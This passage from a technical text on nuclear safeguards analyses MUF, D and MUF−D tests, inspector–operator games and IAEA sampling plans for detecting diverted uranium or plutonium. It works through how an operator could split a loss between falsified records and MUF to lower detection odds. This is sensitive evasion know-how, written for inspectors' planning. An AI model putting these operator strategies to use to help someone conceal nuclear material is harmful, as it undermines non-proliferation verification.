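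The goal is again 75 kg of U-235. At 3% enrichment, 2,500 kg of uranium contains this amount, which is 1.25% of the smallest plant's annual throughput and 0.42% of the largest plant's. Reardon and colleagues wanted a 95% detection probability with a 5% false alarm probability per year. The two larger plants take stock twice a year, so each test at those plants has a false alarm probability of 2.53%.

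In this model the operator can remove material in two ways. One is to falsify single items so heavily that one measurement would expose them. The other, which the study calls diversion into MUF−D, combines small biases in many records with removals that the operator leaves unexplained in MUF. The calculation assumes that the operator chooses the best mix. It also sets the variance of D during a diversion at four times its normal value, because uneven falsification adds scatter.

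The detection probability depends mainly on the size of the plant and on the stage at which the inspector measures the product. These are the results for plants whose inventory is about a third of their annual throughput:

| What the inspector measures | Random and systematic error | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel assemblies | 1% | 31.8% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| Fuel rods | 0.5% | 67.2% | 19.4% | 11.3% |
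| Pellets, existing methods | 0.1% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| Pellets, possible future methods | 0.05% | 90.8% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

These are overall probabilities, but in the 400- and 600-tonne plants they are almost the same as those for the MUF−D path alone, because the operator's best choice there is to falsify no item heavily.

None of the combinations reaches a 95% detection probability, and the worst is hardly better than having no test. In that case, a systematic error of 1% on 600 tonnes is 6,000 kg, so the goal quantity is only 0.42 standard deviations even if all other errors are zero. With a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, the power formula gives a detection probability of about 6%, close to the 6.4% in the table.

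By contrast, 2,500 kg would be more than 12 standard deviations of MUF−D in the IAEA's plant, which handles 240 tonnes. Most of the difference comes from the assumed measurement errors. Reardon and colleagues give the inspector the same errors as the operator for everything except the finished product. For analysing the material received, they assume a systematic error of 0.14%, while the IAEA's example assumes 0.017%, plus 0.054% for differences between laboratories. The standard deviation of the operator's MUF is also larger in the 200-tonne plant, at 596 kg compared with 212 kg in the IAEA's.

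Improving the pellet measurements soon brings little benefit. Halving the error from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the detection probability at the 400-tonne plant by only 3.5 percentage points, because the hexafluoride cylinders and the scrap now cause most of the variance. Scrap matters even more when the plant keeps a large inventory. With about 80% of annual throughput in stock and existing pellet measurements, the detection probability at the 400-tonne plant is 31.7%. Halving the pellet error raises it to 32.8%, whereas reducing the inspector's scrap errors from around 2% to 0.5% raises it to 47.0%. Reardon and colleagues suggest that operators recover scrap sooner, to keep less in stock, or dissolve it to make it easier to measure.

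In a companion study from the same laboratory, *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, Mullen and Reardon (1981) varied seven features of such plants and their inspections together. They found that the inspector's measurement capability, the goal quantity and the throughput had the greatest effect on detection. The operator's measurement capability was also varied but was not among these three. This fits the algebra of MUF−D, in which the operator's systematic errors cancel.

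Pellets are the easiest product to measure accurately, but the operator can still tamper with them while loading them into rods, after the inspector has checked them. Assemblies leave little opportunity for tampering if the inspector checks them just before shipment, but in 1981 no suitable instrument existed, and Reardon and colleagues considered even the 1% error in their calculation optimistic. Rods are a compromise, since an operator would need nearly 1,000 dummy rods to divert 75 kg of U-235. The study concludes that inspectors who verify the pellets probably could not detect small falsifications after the loading station without additional measures such as surveillance.

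## A reprocessing plant near Buffalo: operator and inspector as players in a game

An inspector who tests D and MUF separately gives the operator a reason to split the loss between falsification and diversion into MUF. In *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975) calculated how well two separate tests can perform against an operator who does this. Their example is the Nuclear Fuel Services reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel to recover the plutonium.

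They treat the inspection as a game in which each side chooses its strategy knowing that the other will do the same. The operator wants to remove an amount M with the smallest chance of detection, and the inspector wants to make that smallest chance as large as possible.

### The plant and the two tests

The plant takes stock twice a year, so one balance covers six months. The operator finds the plutonium in each batch of dissolved fuel from its volume and the concentration in a sample. The product is weighed instead, which removes the scale's systematic error because the operator subtracts the weight of the empty container. The study assumes that each inventory figure can be wrong by up to 1 kg in either direction. The variance of MUF is then:

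| Part of the balance | Variance (kg² of plutonium) |
|---|---|
| Dissolved fuel received | 8.56 |
| Product | 6.84 |
| Liquid waste | 0.96 |
| Beginning and ending inventory | 0.67 |
| Total | 17.03 |

The standard deviation of MUF is 4.13 kg. Waste adds little to it, although a single waste sample has a random error of 50%.

The inspector watches the stocktaking and trusts the volumes, weights and sampling, which are automated and assumed to be tamperproof. The operator can therefore falsify only the concentrations, which the inspector checks for a random sample of batches, using the same methods as the operator. The operator could dilute some of the samples of dissolved fuel, so that less plutonium seems to arrive, make the product and waste samples more concentrated, or write down false figures to the same effect. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic find that the inspector should spend practically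 all of the effort on the product. With a small budget, the inspector would check one batch of dissolved fuel and one of waste, and spend the rest on product batches.

Suppose the operator diverts a total of M, hiding M₁ in MUF and M₂ by falsifying measurements. The average of MUF is then M₁, and the average of −D is M₂ if the comparison captures the whole falsification. The inspector raises an alarm if either MUF or −D exceeds its threshold, and then has to find the cause.

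Two tests give two chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, their false alarm probabilities α₁ and α₂ would have to satisfy

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) = 1 − α

With α = 5% divided equally, each test gets 2.53%, and its threshold rises from 1.645 to 1.955 standard deviations.

The inspector chooses α₁ and α₂ without knowing how the operator will divide M. The detection probability for each choice depends on that division, so the inspector picks the α₁ and α₂ that make the lowest possible detection probability as high as possible. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call this value the guaranteed probability of detection, because the operator cannot lower it by dividing M differently.

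They calculated it for 10 kg of plutonium and α = 5%. The operator's best division is approximately

M₁ / σ(MUF) = M₂ / σ(D)

so the noisier statistic gets the larger share. The inspector's best reply is approximately to give both tests the same false alarm probability.

The guarantee depends on σ(D), and so on how many batches the inspector checks. For illustration, suppose the variance of D is twice that of MUF, as it would be if both sides had equal and mainly systematic errors. Then σ(D) is 5.83 kg, and the operator diverts 4.1 kg into MUF and falsifies 5.9 kg. Each amount is about one standard deviation of the statistic it affects, well below the threshold of 1.955, so each test has a 17% chance of signalling. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one signals would be 31%. If the operator had diverted the whole 10 kg into MUF, that chance would be 69%.

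In some of the study's calculations, checking more batches makes detection less likely. This happens when the falsified amount is below the threshold for −D, so that the test detects it only if chance pushes the result upwards. Checking more batches reduces the scatter due to uneven falsification, which can lower the chance of detection by more than the accompanying fall in the threshold raises it. Such a case does not show that extra measurements are useless, because the operator would not choose the same division after the inspector had taken them.

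### When the correlation matters

The two tests are not independent, because MUF and D both contain the operator's errors, which makes MUF and −D negatively correlated. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic nevertheless conclude that the inspector can neglect the correlation in practice. Their curves with and without it coincide when the inspection effort is 10% of the maximum or less. However, the IAEA's 1982 manual warns that neglecting the correlation can lead to "totally erroneous conclusions".

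Both can be right, because the size of the mistake depends on what the inspector is calculating. Suppose the MUF test signals with probability p and the D test with probability q. If the tests are independent, at least one signals with probability p + q − pq. A negative correlation makes it less likely that both signal, which raises this probability by at most pq.

For false alarms, p and q are both 2.53% and pq is 0.06%, so the inspector can safely ignore the correlation when setting thresholds. In the illustration for the Buffalo plant, p and q are both 17% and pq is about 3%. If the two parties have no errors in common, the correlation is −0.71 and the detection probability is 34%. An inspector who ignored the correlation would calculate 31%, a slight underestimate.

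The error from treating the two tests as independent is larger when both have a good chance of signalling. In an example from the IAEA manual, the low-enriched fuel plant loses 1,500 kg of uranium, half of it concealed by small falsifications and half diverted into MUF. The probability that both tests miss the loss is 1.0%, but treating them as independent would give 2.7%.

Neglecting the correlation does the most harm when the inspector combines the two statistics. For the same plant, leaving it out would more than triple the calculated variance of MUF−D. Getting the sign wrong is also dangerous, because a positive correlation would make the two tests overlap and miss more diversions.

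### The best single test

Instead of asking how to set two thresholds, the inspector can ask which test of any kind gives the highest guarantee. Suppose first that the operator's division of M is known. MUF and −D then have known averages, which one can write as a column μ = (M₁, M₂). Let X = (MUF, −D) be the observed values, and Σ their covariance matrix:

| | MUF | −D |
|---|---|---|
| MUF | V(MUF) | −cov(MUF, D) |
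| −D | −cov(MUF, D) | V(D) |

If the errors are normal and the operator spreads each falsification evenly over a stratum, Σ is the same with and without diversion. A standard theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then identifies the most powerful test at a given α. It signals when the weighted sum

μᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

is large, and its detection probability is

Φ( √(μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ) − z(1−α) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below x.

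The operator wants to make μᵀΣ⁻¹μ as small as possible while M₁ and M₂ still add up to M. Write u for the column (1, 1). At the minimum, Σ⁻¹μ must be a multiple of u, because otherwise the operator could lower the expression by moving a little of M from one component to the other. So μ is a multiple of Σu, and since its components add up to M,

μ* = M Σu / (uᵀ Σ u)

Putting this into the inspector's weighted sum gives equal weights to MUF and −D. The most powerful test against the operator's best division is therefore a test on their sum, MUF−D. Its variance is uᵀΣu, and the detection probability becomes

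Φ( M / σ(MUF−D) − z(1−α) )

This is the highest probability the inspector can guarantee with a test based on MUF and D. The inspector achieves it by using MUF−D, because the average of MUF−D is M however the operator divides M. If the operator chooses μ*, no other such test can do better. These strategies form a saddle point, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

The operator's division takes a simple form once the covariance is written as V(MUF) − V0, where V0 is the variance of the errors that both parties share:

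diverted into MUF: M × V0 / V(MUF−D)

falsified: M × (V(D) − V(MUF) + V0) / V(MUF−D)

In the low-enriched uranium plant, V0 is zero, so the operator falsifies all of M. The IAEA's other main example is a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium. In that plant, V0 is 2.23 kg² and V(MUF−D) is 21.04 kg², so the operator falsifies about 89% of M and diverts the other 11% into MUF. If M is 8 kg of plutonium, the operator falsifies 7.15 kg and diverts 0.85 kg into MUF, and the guaranteed detection probability is 41% with α = 2.5%.

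Shared errors change the division because they affect MUF and MUF−D alike. If an honest plant had a high MUF−D, its MUF would on average be somewhat high too. An operator who falsified the entire loss would leave MUF at zero on average, and the inspector could use this mismatch as evidence. The operator can remove the mismatch by diverting the right amount into MUF. Without shared errors, MUF and MUF−D are uncorrelated, so there is no mismatch to remove.

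If V(D) is again twice V(MUF) and there are no shared errors, MUF−D has the same standard deviation as MUF at the Buffalo plant. The inspector would have a 78% chance of detecting a 10 kg loss with MUF−D, compared with about a third with the two separate tests.

In *Accountancy Verification*, a chapter of their textbook *Compliance Quantified* (1996), Avenhaus and Morton Canty ask whether an inspector should use the operator's suspect data at all. The algebra gives a partial answer. When there are no shared errors and the operator falsifies everything, MUF alone contains no evidence of the loss. But the inspector still needs the declared values of the sampled items for the paired comparison.

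### What the published proof assumes

*Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) derived this result in a study of a plant near Hanau in Germany that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma and lets the operator choose the worst division, as above. It assumes normal errors, an operator who falsifies every item in a class by the same amount, and a covariance of MUF and D equal to the variance of MUF. The last condition makes V0 zero, so the operator falsifies everything in the published solution. Without that condition, the same argument gives the division with shared errors.

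They warn that an inspector still needs MUF, because a test on D alone would miss a loss diverted entirely into MUF.

MUF−D gives the best guarantee, but it isn't the best test against every operator. Avenhaus and colleagues compare it with separate tests for a loss of 5 kg, using a MUF variance of 8.33 kg² and two different variances of D. With α = 5%, divided equally between the separate tests, the detection probabilities work out as follows:

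| | V(D) = 52.6 kg² | V(D) = 16 kg² |
|---|---|---|
| MUF−D, any division | 19% | 56% |
| Separate tests, everything falsified | 13% | 27% |
| Separate tests, everything diverted into MUF | 43% | 44% |
| Separate tests, operator's best division | 13% | 22% |

When the inspector's measurements are poor, as in the middle column, subtracting D adds so much noise that a separate MUF test is more likely to catch a careless operator who diverts everything into MUF. Avenhaus and colleagues show that when V(D) is more than twice V(MUF), separate tests can do better for some divisions. When V(D) is less than twice V(MUF), MUF−D is more precise than MUF itself. It did better than separate tests in all their examples, though they could not prove that it always does.

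If the operator falsifies only some items, the variance of D depends on how much of the loss is falsified, so the detection probability for MUF−D is no longer the same for every division of the loss between falsification and diversion into MUF. In the IAEA's example for the low-enriched uranium plant, 900 kg is missing. If the operator falsifies 400 kg and diverts 500 kg into MUF, the test detects the loss with 84% probability. If only 100 kg is falsified, the probability is 89%.

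In this example the loss is well above the alarm threshold, so extra scatter helps the operator by sometimes bringing the result below it. If the loss were below the threshold, scatter would hurt the operator by sometimes pushing the result above it. The IAEA's rule for its worst-case calculations follows from this. Once the operator has decided how much to hide in heavily falsified items, the remaining loss should go into small falsifications if it exceeds the threshold and into MUF if it does not.

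The proof also covers only a single balance period. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* extends the analysis to a sequence of periods and finds that MUF−D is no longer optimal. The best statistic still combines MUF and D, but with weights that depend on their variances.

### Estimating the division from the data

An inspector who doesn't want to prepare only for the worst division could estimate the most likely one from the data. Goldman and Beedgen's likelihood-ratio test does this by finding the combination of loss and falsification that best fits the two balances. They compared it with separate tests on D and MUF in 1982, in a collaboration between Los Alamos and Karlsruhe.

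In their model, the operator's and the inspector's balances have independent errors. The results below are for a loss of 3 kg, a standard deviation of 1 kg for each balance, and a false alarm probability of 5%. The last two columns follow from the same model but are not in their paper.

| Falsified | Likelihood ratio | Separate tests, as published | Separate tests, correct sign | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
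| 0 kg | 99% | 85% | 87% | 91% |
| 1 kg | 94% | 53% | 62% | 91% |
| 2 kg | 88% | 38% | 46% | 91% |
| 3 kg | 85% | 62% | 59% | 91% |

The published figures for the separate tests fit a correlation of +0.71 between MUF and −D. In the model, the correlation should be −0.71, because an operator's error that raises MUF lowers −D. With the correct sign and α divided equally, the separate tests do better for most divisions, but still much worse than the other two methods.

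The likelihood-ratio test performs best when the operator falsifies nothing, because both balances then show the whole loss and the test can use them together. When the operator falsifies the whole loss, the test does worse than MUF−D because it also allows for the operator falsifying only part of the loss or none of it. It does not always beat separate tests either, although Goldman and Beedgen conclude that it gives far better protection. If the inspector's balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg and the operator falsifies the whole 3 kg, their table gives the likelihood-ratio test a detection probability of 13%, compared with 16% for the separate tests. MUF−D would reach 19% in the same case.

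In another of their examples, the operator's balance shows 3 kg missing and the inspector's shows a gain of 3 kg, each again with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The separate tests raise an alarm because MUF is too high, but the likelihood-ratio test does not. MUF−D is −3 kg, so a one-sided test on it would not raise an alarm either. Goldman and Beedgen consider this case less worrying than a loss that only the inspector's balance shows. But the two balances differ by more than four standard deviations, so at least one of them is probably wrong, and an inspector who calculated only MUF−D would not notice the discrepancy.

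### One test or two

The IAEA manual makes the comparison for complete inspections, which also include quick checks for heavily falsified items. One version of the inspection adds a test on MUF−D to these checks, and the other adds separate tests on D and MUF. The operator can divide the loss between heavily falsified items, small falsifications and MUF. These are the lowest detection probabilities that the manual finds:

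| Plant and loss | With MUF−D | With D and MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium, 1,500 kg | 93% | 90% |
| Mixed oxide, 8 kg of plutonium | 41% | 23% |

The manual tried only a limited number of divisions, so the true minimum for the separate tests could be somewhat lower still.

The operator's best strategy depends on which tests the inspector uses. If the inspector uses MUF−D, the operator of the uranium plant does best to hide 1,050 kg in heavily falsified items and divert 450 kg into MUF. If the inspector uses separate tests, the best division found is 375 kg in heavily falsified items, 750 kg in small falsifications and 375 kg in MUF.

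At the mixed-oxide plant, the operator's best reply to MUF−D is to divert all 8 kg into MUF. This differs from the 89% falsification calculated above because the manual allows for uneven falsification, which adds scatter. The extra scatter would help the inspector when the loss is below the 9 kg alarm threshold. With even falsification, every division of the 8 kg would give the same 41% chance of detection by MUF−D, and the 89% matters only because it keeps the inspector from finding a better test.

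Separate tests of MUF and D are still useful because they immediately give some idea of where an error, loss or diversion comes from, which a combination without a physical meaning would not do in the same way. A high MUF with an unremarkable D suggests unmeasured losses or diversion into MUF, while a strongly negative D gives the inspector reason to check the declared values. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic kept the separate tests for this reason, after considering two uncorrelated combinations that would have made their formulas much simpler.

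Avenhaus and colleagues add a practical reason. Operators sometimes test MUF for their own purposes. If the inspector then calculates another balance from both parties' data, the two results may contradict each other, which could be complicated to resolve. They also point out, in favour of MUF−D, that its threshold does not depend on the operator's systematic errors, which the inspector would find hard to check.

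An inspector can largely have both advantages by using MUF−D to decide whether to raise an alarm, then looking at MUF, D and the individual strata to find the cause. These further tests do not change the false alarm probability as long as they are not used to raise alarms. The manual's inspection with MUF−D works in much the same way.

### Payoffs and deterrence

The game so far has been zero-sum, so any gain in detection probability for the inspector is an equal loss for the operator. *Inspector Leadership*, another chapter of *Compliance Quantified*, questions whether this is realistic. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, so their interests are not completely opposed. The game also leaves out the option of diverting nothing, which operators choose in the vast majority of cases.

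A simple model can include both. Suppose that an operator gains g from an undetected diversion, loses b if the inspector detects it and loses h from a false alarm. An honest operator without an alarm gains and loses nothing. With false alarm probability α and detection probability 1−β, the average results are

honest: −hα

diverting: gβ − b(1−β)

Honesty is at least as good for the operator when

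1−β ≥ (g + hα) / (g + b)

If the operator's loss from detection is nine times the gain from a successful diversion, and the loss from a false alarm equals that gain, a detection probability of 10.5% is enough to deter diversion at α = 5%. If the loss from detection only equals the gain, the detection probability has to be 52.5%. A detection probability far below 95% can therefore deter an operator who has a lot to lose.

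The choice of test affects which operators are deterred. At the mixed-oxide plant, MUF−D guarantees a 41% probability of detection, and the separate tests guarantee at most 23%. Ignoring the small loss from false alarms, MUF−D deters an operator whose loss if detected would be at least 1.4 times the possible gain. With the separate tests, the loss would have to be at least 3.4 times the gain.

The inspector can also benefit from announcing the plan in advance. Suppose the two sides instead choose at the same time. If the inspector expected the operator to be honest, he would raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and diversion would become attractive. If he expected a diversion, he would lower the threshold, and the operator would prefer to be honest. In the only stable outcome, the operator diverts with some probability and the inspector sets α so that honesty and diversion are equally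 good for the operator.

If the inspector now announces that same α and commits to it, diversion still brings the operator no advantage, and if the inspector makes α very slightly larger, the operator strictly prefers honesty. The inspector then loses only from false alarms and no longer from diversions. The operator is practically no worse off, because honesty and diversion were equally good before. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this kind of commitment leadership.

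The inspector can announce thresholds and sample sizes, but not which items will be measured. The operator also has to believe the announcement. Once the operator is behaving honestly, the inspector could save trouble by quietly raising the threshold, and an operator who expected this would no longer be deterred. A written procedure that the inspector cannot change between inspections makes the announcement easier to believe.

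An obvious objection is that nobody knows the values of g, b and h. A state's gain from a few kilograms of plutonium and its loss from exposure are political judgements, and the inspector's losses are hardly easier to estimate. The chapter on leadership itself raises the question of whether deterrence can be quantified.

Fixing α in advance makes the expected loss from false alarms the same whatever test the inspector uses. If the operator diverts M, a higher β improves the operator's average result and worsens the inspector's, whatever the exact values of g and b. The operator therefore wants the highest β and the inspector the lowest, so this is again the zero-sum game, which can be solved without knowing the payoffs. The payoffs matter only for choosing α and for judging whether the guaranteed detection probability is enough to deter the operator. When hα is small, that judgement depends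 only on the ratio of b to g, so the inspector does not have to put a value on each separately.

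## A stratum of containers: a few large falsifications or many small ones

MUF−D gives the best guarantee when the operator falsifies every item in a stratum by the same amount. An operator can also empty a few containers, or take a moderate amount from each of a larger number. The inspector then also needs to compare measurements of individual containers, and can no longer rely on the usual variance of D.

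The IAEA's 1982 manual calls an item with a wrong declared value a defect. A gross defect is large enough to show up in a quick check, such as tipping a container to see whether its weight is about right. A medium defect passes the quick check but shows up when the container is measured accurately. Small defects are hard to tell from measurement error in any one container and show up mainly in D, where they add up.

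### Hiding 8 kg in 200 containers

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, use an example with 200 items. The operator's measurements have a random error of 1% and the inspector's 5%, and each party's systematic error is a tenth of its random error. Suppose that each item is a container with a declared content of 1 kg of plutonium, and that the inspector re-measures 20 of them. The difference between the declared and inspected values of an honest container then has a standard deviation of

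√(10² + 50² + 1² + 5²) = 51 g

In the item-by-item test that Burr and colleagues describe, the inspector raises an alarm if any declared value exceeds the inspector's measurement by more than three standard deviations, here 154 g. With 20 containers and no falsification, the chance of a false alarm is 2.7%.

For D, the inspector scales the average of the 20 differences up to 200 containers. Its standard deviation is

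200 × √((10² + 50²)/20 + 1² + 5²) = 2,498 g

or 2.5 kg. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the test on D signals when the inspector finds at least 4.1 kg less than the operator declared.

The operator wants to hide 8 kg, one significant quantity. The probability that each test signals depends on how many containers the operator falsifies:

| Containers falsified | Missing from each | Item-by-item test | Test on D |
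|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 kg | 59% | 59% |
| 16 | 0.5 kg | 83% | 71% |
| 40 | 0.2 kg | 98% | 82% |
| 80 | 0.1 kg | 71% | 88% |
| 200 | 0.04 kg | 23% | 94% |

The item-by-item column follows from a formula that Burr and colleagues give for the chance of missing every falsified container:

Σ A_i B_i

A_i is the probability that the sample contains exactly i falsified containers, and B_i is the probability that none of those i shows an operator–inspector difference above the threshold. When 40 containers are each 0.2 kg short, a sample of 20 contains four of them on average, and each has an 82% chance of showing a difference above the 154 g threshold. The inspector is therefore very unlikely to miss all of them. All the measurements share a systematic error, so the chances for different containers are not quite independent, but that hardly matters with errors this small.

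D is weaker against medium defects. If the sample contains a single half-empty container, the item-by-item test will almost certainly detect it. But the container raises D by only 5 kg on average, so close to the threshold that measurement error keeps D below it more than a third of the time.

If all 200 containers are 40 g short, each shortfall is less than one standard deviation of a single difference, so no container stands out. But the average of 20 differences has a standard deviation of only 12.5 g, and 40 g is more than three times that.

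Neither test does well against eight empty containers, because about 42% of the inspector's samples include none of them. To lower that percentage, the inspector has to sample more containers, since a better instrument would not change it.

### Choosing how many containers to check

If the operator falsifies c of N containers and the inspector checks n at random, the probability of missing all of them is approximately (1 − n/N)^c. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

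n = N (1 − β^(1/c))

This is the sample size formula in the IAEA's manual. The operator is most likely to escape this kind of check by falsifying as few containers as possible, so for gross defects c, the number of falsified containers, is the goal quantity divided by the content of one container. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of eight empty containers among 200, the inspector has to check 63.

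The operator can respond by taking slightly less from each container than the quick check can detect. If that check is sure to reveal a container that is at least half empty, the operator must falsify 16 containers instead of eight. The formula then requires accurate measurements of 35 containers. For planning, the IAEA assumes that the quick check is certain to reveal any defect above a fixed limit and miss any below it. It suggests a limit of four standard deviations of the difference between the operator's and inspector's figures. A real instrument would often reveal somewhat smaller defects too, so this assumption makes the sample of accurate measurements larger than necessary.

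In the low-enriched uranium plant, the powder arrives in 12,000 containers of 20 kg, and the goal in this example is to detect a loss of 1,500 kg with 95% probability. The operator could empty 75 containers or take 4 kg from each of 375. The required sample sizes are:

| Falsification in the powder | Test | Containers in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 75 containers emptied | Quick check | 470 |
| 375 containers with a fifth missing | Accurate measurement of single containers | 96 |
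| Small amounts missing from many containers | D for the whole plant | 8 |

D needs so few powder containers because it combines results from all seven strata, with a planned sample of 40 for the whole plant. The inspector uses the larger of the two samples for accurate measurements, here 96, so D is more precise in practice than planned. The quick checks cover 994 containers across the plant.

Dividing the loss among several strata makes any one sample less likely to reveal it but does not lower the overall chance of detection, because of how the formula sets the sample sizes. If the operator hides a fraction w of the goal quantity in one stratum, the inspector misses it there with probability β^w. The probability of missing everything is the product of these probabilities, which equals β because the fractions add up to 1. In the IAEA's example, an operator hides 400 kg in the powder, 1,000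 kg in the pellets and 100 kg in the ending scrap. The inspector has a 45%, 14% and 81% chance of missing these amounts, respectively, but only a 4.9% chance of missing all three. The same rule covers any mixture of gross and medium defects.

The rule fails if the inspector checks one stratum less thoroughly than the others. Suppose 900 kg, or 60% of the goal quantity, goes into gross or medium defects. With β at 5% everywhere, the inspector has an 83% chance of finding at least one of these defects. If β for the quick checks in one stratum is 50%, and the operator can put all 900 kg there, the chance falls to 34%.

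The IAEA also assumes that these checks never cause false alarms, since an honest stratum contains no defects to find. This assumption is too optimistic for large samples. If the inspector checked 470 honest containers against a threshold of three standard deviations, at least one would exceed it 47% of the time. A threshold of four would reduce this to 1.5%.

### How uneven falsification changes the variance of D

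As with the empty drums in the error-free plant, D depends partly on how many falsified containers happen to be in the sample. When c containers are each short by the same amount and the total is M, this adds

M² × (N − n) / (n(N − 1)) × (N/c − 1)

to the variance of D. The last factor is zero when c equals N and grows as the operator concentrates the loss in fewer containers.

In the stratum with 200 containers, measurement error gives D a variance of 6.2 kg², with 5.2 from random error and 1.0 from systematic error. Chance in which containers the inspector samples adds 4.3 kg² if the operator falsifies 80 containers, 11.6 for 40, 33.3 for 16 and 69.5 for eight.

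Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, gives a more general result that does not depend on why the declared values are wrong. He treats the discrepancies as a fixed set of numbers, one per item, whether they come from diversion, clerical mistakes or the operator's measurement errors. The variance of D then has one term for drawing a sample from this set and another for the inspector's measurement uncertainty. Franklin also shows how to estimate the variance after an inspection from the declared values, the inspected values and the inspector's uncertainty. But the estimate uses only the sampled items, so in the 42% of samples with no empty container, the differences would look like those of a stratum with no falsified values.

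*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a 1987 Los Alamos paper, splits the variance of MUF−D into three components under very general assumptions about measurements and sampling. The inspection's sensitivity to a given kind of falsification depends on one or more of these components, so a planner can see where extra effort would help.

The 1987 paper warns against the usual normal calculation, and the eight empty containers show how misleading it can be. It gives D a 94% chance of signalling whenever 8 kg is missing, but the true figure here is 59%. Using the larger standard deviation of 8.7 kg lowers the normal estimate only to 67%. D is not normally distributed, because each empty container in the sample adds 10 kg to it, so its values cluster around 0, 10 and 20 kg.

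The IAEA's manual approximates the effect of uneven falsification with an inflation factor. It keeps the normal distribution but multiplies the random part of D's variance by up to four when material is missing. The IAEA calls four a reasonable upper bound and says it corresponds to falsifying items by about 3.5 times their random error. The formula above gives a similar result. In a large stratum, the sampling variance for a given falsification per item is greatest when the operator falsifies half of the items, and the random variance then grows by a factor of about 1 + 3.5²/4, which is 4.1.

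In the stratum with 200 containers, the actual factor is 3.2 when the operator takes 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers, but more than 14 when the operator empties eight containers. The manual's limit is therefore reasonable for D only if the inspector relies on checks of individual containers to find the larger defects.

The choice of factor considerably changes how many containers the inspector must measure. For the uranium plant, the IAEA calculates that detecting 1,500 kg with 97.5% probability using MUF−D requires measuring 37 containers if the factor is four and 15 if it is one.

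### The uranium plant with planned sample sizes

For evaluating a finished plan, the IAEA lets the factor grow with the amount that the operator hides in small falsifications:

factor = 1 + (amount in small falsifications) / σ_s, but at most 4

Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the errors in D that more measurements would not reduce, which is 296 kg in this plan. The IAEA chose this relationship for its simplicity and expected that someone could derive a more exact one.

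With the planned sample of 40 containers, and one laboratory instead of several, the variance of D is about 137,800 kg², of which 50,100 kg² is random. Subtracting the variance of MUF, 45,010 kg², leaves 92,800 kg² for MUF−D. This gives a standard deviation of 305 kg and an alarm threshold of 501 kg. The threshold was 333 kg in the earlier calculation, which used 214 containers and several laboratories.

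These figures explain the two detection probabilities given earlier for a loss of 900 kg, which exceeds the threshold by 399 kg. With 400 kg in small falsifications and the rest in MUF, the factor is 2.35 and the standard deviation of MUF−D rises from 305 to about 400 kg. The excess is then one standard deviation, so the detection probability is 84%. With only 100 kg in small falsifications, the factor is 1.34 and the standard deviation is 331 kg. The excess is then 1.2 standard deviations, and the probability is 89%.

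An operator who has to hide 1,500 kg can also use gross and medium defects. If the inspector's samples contain none of these, they have no effect on D, and MUF−D responds only to the rest of the loss. The probability that the whole loss escapes is therefore the product of two probabilities, as in these cases from the manual:

| In gross and medium defects | Remainder | Item checks miss | MUF−D misses | Everything escapes |
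|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 1,500 kg in small falsifications | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 600 kg | 900 kg in small falsifications | 30% | 21% | 6.3% |
| 1,050 kg | 450 kg into MUF | 12% | 57% | 7.0% |
| 1,500 kg | None | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |

The third row shows the operator's best mixture. The 450 kg outside the gross and medium defects is just below the threshold of the MUF−D test, so the test misses it more than half the time. But the operator gains little by finding the exact optimum, since any mixture with 600 to 1,200 kg in gross and medium defects gives an escape probability between 6% and 7%.

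### Adding D to current sampling plans

The IAEA's current plans also combine several methods. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes plans that use many cheap non-destructive measurements, taken without opening the container, and fewer precise laboratory analyses. The plans aim to reach an overall detection probability while minimizing inspection time, shipping, laboratory work and disruption to the plant.

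According to Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, these plans assume that the inspector will use only item-by-item tests. But Burr and colleagues describe inspection data as undergoing both an item-by-item test and a test on D, so a plan that ignores D leaves out some of the protection the data can provide. Because D is better at detecting small biases, Krieger and colleagues analyse plans that use both tests for a single stratum. They ask whether the inspector could then take smaller samples and still achieve the required detection probability. In an earlier study, *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2019) used analysis and simulation to compare using both tests with using either one alone.

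The stratum with 200 containers illustrates what D can add to the item-by-item test. If the inspector uses only the item-by-item test, the operator's best choice in the table is to take 40 g from every container, with a 23% chance of detection. If the inspector uses both tests, this is a poor choice because D alone detects it 94% of the time. The best of the five choices is then to empty eight containers, with a 61% chance of detection. Emptying seven and taking the last kilogram in small amounts from the others would be slightly better for the operator, with about a 59% chance of detection.

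Part of this improvement comes from accepting more false alarms, because the two tests together have a false alarm probability of about 7%. If the inspector used only item-by-item tests and lowered their threshold to reach the same 7%, the detection probability would rise from 23% to only about 45%. With the original threshold and no test on D, the inspector would have to measure more than 70 containers instead of 20 to detect the evenly spread falsification with 61% probability.

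D can therefore replace many accurate measurements that a plan needs to find small biases, but not the quick checks. Against eight empty containers, adding D raises the detection probability only from 59% to 61%, and almost all of the increase comes from false alarms in samples that contain no empty container. If the sample size was chosen to detect emptied containers, adding D does not make a smaller sample safe.

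### Containers with different contents

*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) points out that the IAEA's methods also make the simplifying assumption that all items in a stratum contain the same mass of nuclear material before any diversion.

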